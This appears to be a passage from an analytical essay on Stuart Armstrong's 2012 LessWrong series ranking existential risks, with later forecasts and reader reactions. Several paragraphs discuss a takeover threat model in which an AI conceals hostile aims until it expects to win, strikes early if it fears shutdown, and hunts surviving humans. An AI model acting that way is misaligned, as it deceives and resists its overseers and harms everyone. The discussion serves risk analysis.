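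The difficulty has moved from defining values to making sure that a system acts on them. A machine that can explain what people mean by human rights can still be unsafe, because it may give those rights no weight when it acts. Training also makes checking harder in one respect, because programmers can't find a trained network's goals by reading its numbers the way they can read code line by line. Bug-free code would help little if the fault lay in what the network had learned.

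Armstrong had noticed part of this change by 2015. His AI chapter mentions Cyc, a project that had been trying since 1984 to write down all of human common sense as formal rules. He wrote that human-level tasks take far more information than anyone can easily program by hand, and gave this as a reason for the interest in machine learning. The chapter also describes a 2013 survey of safety proposals, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which found that the most promising long-term approaches had an AI learn human values.

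Armstrong also wrote in 2012 that all the solutions so far had "turned out to be very inadequate", but he didn't name any. The same survey partly supports this claim, because it found serious problems or limited effectiveness in many of the proposals. A reader objected that nobody had tested the solutions. The reader said that people had found or suggested potential problems, but that many of the proposals might work, depending on technological and social factors.

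Another commenter replied that if a superhuman AI could destroy humanity, its controls would be the most safety-critical technology in history. The commenter said the builders should act as if they were handling antimatter, and leave the AI switched off unless they could prove with high certainty that the controls would work perfectly.

Both commenters could be right. An untested proposal hasn't been shown to be inadequate, so Armstrong overstated what anyone knew. Still, "might work" is a poor reason to switch on something that could kill everyone. But the second commenter's rule requires a proof that no developer can give for a large trained network, and developers keep releasing these networks.

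Some restraint has occurred without proof. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that had already been released.

### Finishing the job

The main argument for the ranking, in the entry's last sentence, is that other disasters leave survivors, but an AI bent on removing humanity could hunt them down and "finish the job". A nuclear winter eventually lifts, and a plague that has killed nearly everyone has few people left to carry it to a remote island. An AI could search for the islanders and try another method if its first one failed.

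In 2015 Armstrong added the argument that an AI would attack humans only if it expected to win, and would remain a normal part of society until then. He also argued that an AI that had brought down civilisation could "certainly" drive the remaining humans to extinction. If he is right, AI attacks should rarely end in partial disasters, because an AI that could cause only a partial disaster wouldn't attack.

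This assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately and can safely wait. An AI that expected its makers to shut it down next week might attack despite poor odds. Armstrong accepts in his chapter that people might contain an attack by an AI that had limited intelligence or was forced to act before it was ready. Such an attack could kill a great many people and still fail, which is the kind of partial outcome he thought unlikely.

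Killing everyone is also difficult in practice, and Vermeer's 2025 opinion piece *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argued that it wouldn't be easy even for an AI. Armstrong gave no method in the entry and relied on the AI being clever enough to find one, which is hard to refute but also hard to check.

A third doubt is whether an AI that could kill the last humans would do so, since it might have some use for them. One reader agreed that an AI catastrophe was more likely than the others to be existential, but pointed to a discussion of whether an AI would keep some humans around, or keep records and recreate a few people for experiments.

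If the AI did keep a few humans alive, Armstrong's claim of "total (not partial) human extinction" would be wrong. The disaster would still be existential by Bostrom's definition, because humanity, reduced to a handful of captives, would have lost nearly all its potential. The reader thought the case for AI as the most fearsome risk was strongest on this broader view, which counts it as a loss if most of the accessible universe is put to uses far below its potential.

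### Later estimates

The 2015 report also gives probabilities for the next hundred years. Pamlin and Armstrong define an "infinite impact" as the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. An "infinite threshold" is damage bad enough to set off a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. The report's figures follow, again in the order of the calendar.

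| Risk | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Chance of infinite impact once past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | no difference between the two |

AI is again the most severe, and pandemics are again the exception to an otherwise rising order. Armstrong's chapter calls extremely intelligent AI "a unique risk" because extinction is more likely than lesser impacts. By then he had also moved closer to his readers on two other risks. He described extinction through synthetic biology as unlikely, and thought nanotechnology would probably cause extinction only if civilisation collapsed first and the survivors couldn't rebuild. He also wrote that a safe and very capable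 AI could help prevent most of the other disasters, a benefit the calendar had left out.

The AI figures are much weaker evidence than they appear in the table. They come from Pamlin's part of the report, where Pamlin acknowledges that the only existing estimates were by a small group containing many people with a passion for AI. The range of 0–10% allows for zero risk. The two AI figures match because most experts assumed that an AI able to cross the threshold could also cause the worst outcome, so the match isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

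Even for nuclear war, where there is far more to study, estimates of severity differ by a factor of up to ten thousand. The 2008 survey implies that about one in ten nuclear wars that kill a billion people would end in extinction. The 2015 figure is one in a thousand, and Luke Oman's was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The three estimates have different starting points, and the 2015 figure includes permanent collapse, but these differences hardly explain such a large gap.

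More recent forecasts also rank AI as the most likely risk, which Armstrong had not claimed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points coming from AI. It compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about one in six, with about ten percentage points coming from AI. Ord's total is about three times as high, but AI makes up roughly 60% of both.

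The experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave AI a similar share of the risk, but only if AI advances rapidly by 2030. They considered disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is global catastrophe rather than extinction. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. If progress is slow, the AI figure is 2%, and AI accounts for only about 30% of the total risk.

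In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 threats to human health and judged that two, nuclear war leading to global famine and the malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century. Pandemics were among the other fifteen. Anderson reports that the commission took its probabilities from a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists in the tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 3%, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, put it at 0.4%.

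Armstrong feared an AI with goals of its own, while the commission's concern is people misusing AI, for example to build biological weapons. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* likewise lists AI for its use in military decisions, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). The difference affects severity, because a plague that terrorists design with an AI's help might well miss people on remote islands, whom Armstrong's AI would go after.

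## How readers received the series

LessWrong readers gave the series a lukewarm reception. Each entry has between four and eight points (upvotes minus downvotes) on GreaterWrong's *Existential Risk* topic page. The table compares these scores with those of three other short posts by Armstrong from the same few weeks, and with that of someone else's post about Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

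| Post | Date (2012) | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4 December | 8 | 35 |
| Synthetic biology | 4 December | 8 | 26 |
| Nanotechnology | 5 December | 6 | 25 |
| Pandemics | 6 December | 4 | 21 |
| Artificial intelligence | 7 December | 5 | 5 |
| "The Evil AI Overlord List" (Armstrong) | 20 November | 44 | 80 |
| News of the Cambridge centre | 26 November | 29 | 16 |
| "The challenges of bringing up AIs" (Armstrong) | 10 December | 16 | 27 |
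| "Why (anthropic) probability isn't enough" (Armstrong) | 13 December | 33 | 21 |

### Points and comments

The five entries earned 31 points between them, fewer than "Why (anthropic) probability isn't enough" earned alone. That was Armstrong's only post among the month's fifty highest-scoring, according to GreaterWrong (2012), where fiftieth place took 19 points. At the other end of the scale, GreaterWrong shows a routine notice of a London meetup with 4 points, as many as the pandemics entry. (These may not be exactly the scores of 2012, since people can vote on old posts. One post from that December has 64 points in one copy of the listings and 66 in another.)

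The entries may have scored low because they summarised things regular readers already knew, though this is a guess. It seems likelier than their length or subject, because GreaterWrong also estimates a reading time of one minute for Armstrong's more popular posts, and those covered similar subjects. Two were about AI, and the news from Cambridge was about existential risk in general. A score of eight points could mean that eight people liked a post and nobody disliked it, or that twenty liked it and twelve didn't, and it doesn't count people who read the post without voting.

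Comment counts are no better as a measure of approval, because people comment most when they disagree, and some comments aren't about the entry's argument. In much of the 35-comment nuclear war thread, people argue about whether an untested climate simulation can be trusted. About half a dozen other comments discuss the cobalt bomb, which Armstrong's entry hadn't mentioned. This hypothetical doomsday device would spread radioactive cobalt around the world. Sandberg had calculated that it would need an explosion of at least 960 megatons. A commenter answered that this was only about ten times the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and that a doomsday device could stay where it was built.

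The AI entry's low count of five comments is harder to interpret, because the forum's readers clearly cared about the subject. A November post, "How can I reduce existential risk from AI?", has 92 comments, and one from later in December, on whether unfriendly AI could explain why we see no alien civilisations, has 93. Only two of the five comments broadly supported Armstrong's warning, and the other three questioned or disputed something he had written, which makes it less likely that the entry drew few comments because readers agreed with him.

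Familiarity fits the evidence a little better. LessWrong was reposting old essays that winter, including several from an earlier debate about how suddenly AI might take off, and GreaterWrong shows hardly any comments on these reposts either. There are also more mundane explanations. Comments had fallen with every entry, so some readers may have tired of the countdown. Nobody from FHI seems to have replied in the AI thread, whereas replies from the institute had kept the earlier discussions going. The results of LessWrong's annual survey also appeared that same evening and drew 653 comments.

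### Complaints about the format and the choice of risks

Some readers objected to the series as a whole. In a comment on the synthetic biology entry, one told Armstrong that he was "wasting the attention" he had attracted by not pointing people to anything more detailed. The reply was that little trustworthy material existed, and that finding or producing it was the kind of thing FHI would do with far more resources.

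This may be a fair excuse for synthetic biology in 2012, but not for nuclear war, where Armstrong mentioned "recent modelling" of nuclear winter without naming any of it. Under that entry, readers supplied the reading themselves, linking to a Q&A with Luke Oman, a discussion of what people could eat in a nuclear winter, Sandberg's cobalt calculation and Bostrom's 2002 paper. Armstrong named no reading in the later entries either.

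Another reader was disappointed that the fourth risk, pandemics, was so similar to the second, synthetic biology, and added that it might be hard to tell a natural outbreak from an attack. Nobody replied, but the two did overlap. Armstrong's warning that the traits of an ultimately deadly infection already exist in separate diseases also appears in the synthetic biology thread, where it fits better because a designer can combine traits that natural selection tends to keep apart.

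The commenter who wanted permanent totalitarianism ranked above natural pandemics didn't get an answer either. Permanent totalitarianism was a legitimate candidate by Bostrom's definition, and GreaterWrong's topic page now gives "permanent global totalitarianism" and extinction as its two examples of an existential outcome. Nobody in the thread estimated its probability. That probability would only need to be small for it to rank above natural pandemics, if FHI's survey was right about how unlikely they are to cause extinction and the chance of permanent collapse after a plague is also small.

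The same commenter objected to how the series assigned dangers to technologies. For instance, drones that hunt down survivors might count as a danger of advanced nanotechnology, but people could build them without it.

### List-bias

A commenter on the nanotechnology entry objected that a list of five risks was misleading because it made them look independent. In the commenter's examples, a nuclear war might provoke a counterattack with biological weapons, or someone might use synthetic biology to make a plant that spreads across the Earth and produces dioxin, a long-lasting poison. The commenter thought such interactions could matter more than the "pure risks themselves", and called researchers' attachment to lists "list-bias".

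A hypothetical example shows what a list can hide. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a nuclear war this century and a 10% chance of an engineered plague. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%.$$

But suppose that a war would make a plague much likelier, so that half of all wars come with one. The chance of both is then

$$0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%.$$

A list would show 10% for each risk in both cases, although the double disaster is five times as likely in the second. If people could recover from either disaster alone but not from both together, the list would leave out most of the existential risk.

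Someone replied that the criticism was "reasonable" and gave another example, a big war that makes infrastructure failure more likely. FHI must have known about the problem, since Armstrong's own research interests included how risks interact and, according to a reply in the nuclear war thread, Sandberg was studying how a fragmented population might be vulnerable to other dangers. A commenter in that thread thought humanity was most likely to end through a collapse without recovery, followed much later by a natural disaster, but the countdown had no obvious place for an extinction with two causes.

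The synthetic biology thread in *Mini advent calendar of Xrisks* contains a more detailed scenario, which a commenter called a "multipandemic". The commenter thought that one engineered disease couldn't kill everyone, because people differ, and suggested 50% as a good estimate of how many it might kill. But if 20 such diseases were released together, only about one person in a million would survive all of them. For the population of 2012, that gives

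$$7{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 6{,}700.$$

That is slightly above Oman's estimate of the smallest population that could sustain the species, but the survivors would be scattered across the world, so the commenter expected extinction.

This calculation has its own problem with independence, because it assumes that someone who survives one disease is no likelier than anyone else to survive the next. A reader pointed out that people in government bunkers and the Amazon would act as a reserve. Those people would tend to escape all 20 diseases for the same reason, and if one person in a thousand were out of reach, seven million would survive. The reader added that a weapon aimed at crops might be different. Links between disasters can therefore make extinction less likely as well as more likely. The objection to lists shows that nobody can work out the total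 risk from five separate entries, but it doesn't by itself show that the total is higher than a list suggests.

### The readers' own ranking

The results of a survey of LessWrong's readers appeared on the evening of the AI entry. They included a ranking of disasters by how many readers thought each was the most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The survey had 1,195 responses, about half of them from people who read the forum without posting or commenting.

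| Disaster | Respondents | Share | In the series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 272 | 23% | Yes, under synthetic biology |
| Environmental collapse | 171 | 14.5% | No |
| Unfriendly AI | 160 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 155 | 13.1% | Yes |
| Economic or political collapse | 137 | 11.6% | No |
| Natural pandemic | 99 | 8.4% | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 49 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Asteroid | 43 | 3.6% | No |

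AI came third in the survey, well behind engineered pandemics. This doesn't contradict Armstrong, because the survey asked which disaster was most likely, while he was ranking AI by severity. The survey's threshold also matters, because a disaster that killed 90% of humanity in 2012 would have left 700 million people alive, and Armstrong's main claim about AI concerned what would happen to such survivors.

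The question also allowed only one answer. Someone who thought an engineered plague had a 6% chance of killing that many people and AI had a 5% chance would have chosen the plague, and so would someone who thought AI had no chance at all. The shares therefore show how many people thought each disaster was the most likely, and can't be read as probabilities. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of avoiding a catastrophe altogether was 80%. That leaves about 20% for disaster, close to the 19% that FHI's conference survey had given for outright extinction. Since killing 90% of people is easier than killing everyone, LessWrong's readers seem to have been somewhat more optimistic than the people at the conference.

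A commenter on the results was surprised that almost a third of respondents had chosen one of the two kinds of pandemic, and wondered whether the forum's discussions of existential risk were "somewhat misallocated". The discussions might be misallocated if people should discuss disasters in proportion to their chance of killing 90% of humanity. But someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a 90% loss could reasonably spend more time on AI, even if they expect a pandemic to come first.

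Among people who chose one of the listed disasters, 351 (almost a third) chose one of the three that the series didn't cover. Environmental collapse came second overall, ahead of four of Armstrong's five risks. He may have left it out because it seemed unlikely to kill the last survivors, but the same was true of natural pandemics, which he included. Pamlin and Armstrong's longer 2015 list included ecological catastrophe, collapse of the global system, asteroids and bad global governance.

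The survey can't show whether the series changed anyone's mind. It ran for 23 days and closed before its results came out on 7 December, three and a half days after the first entry. New responses had slowed to about five a day in the survey's last week, so even if it had stayed open until the results came out, fewer than 20 of the 1,195 respondents could have answered after Armstrong started posting. One reader of the AI entry wished the survey had asked for the probability that humans will *ever* build an AI at or above their own level, which Armstrong had also left open.

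Later writers don't seem to have cited the series, which is now found mainly in LessWrong's archives and topic listings. The dispute from its first thread returned in 2020, when Jeffrey Ladish published "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction" on LessWrong. The post has 132 points, more than four times the combined total of Armstrong's five entries, although scores from such different years aren't strictly comparable.
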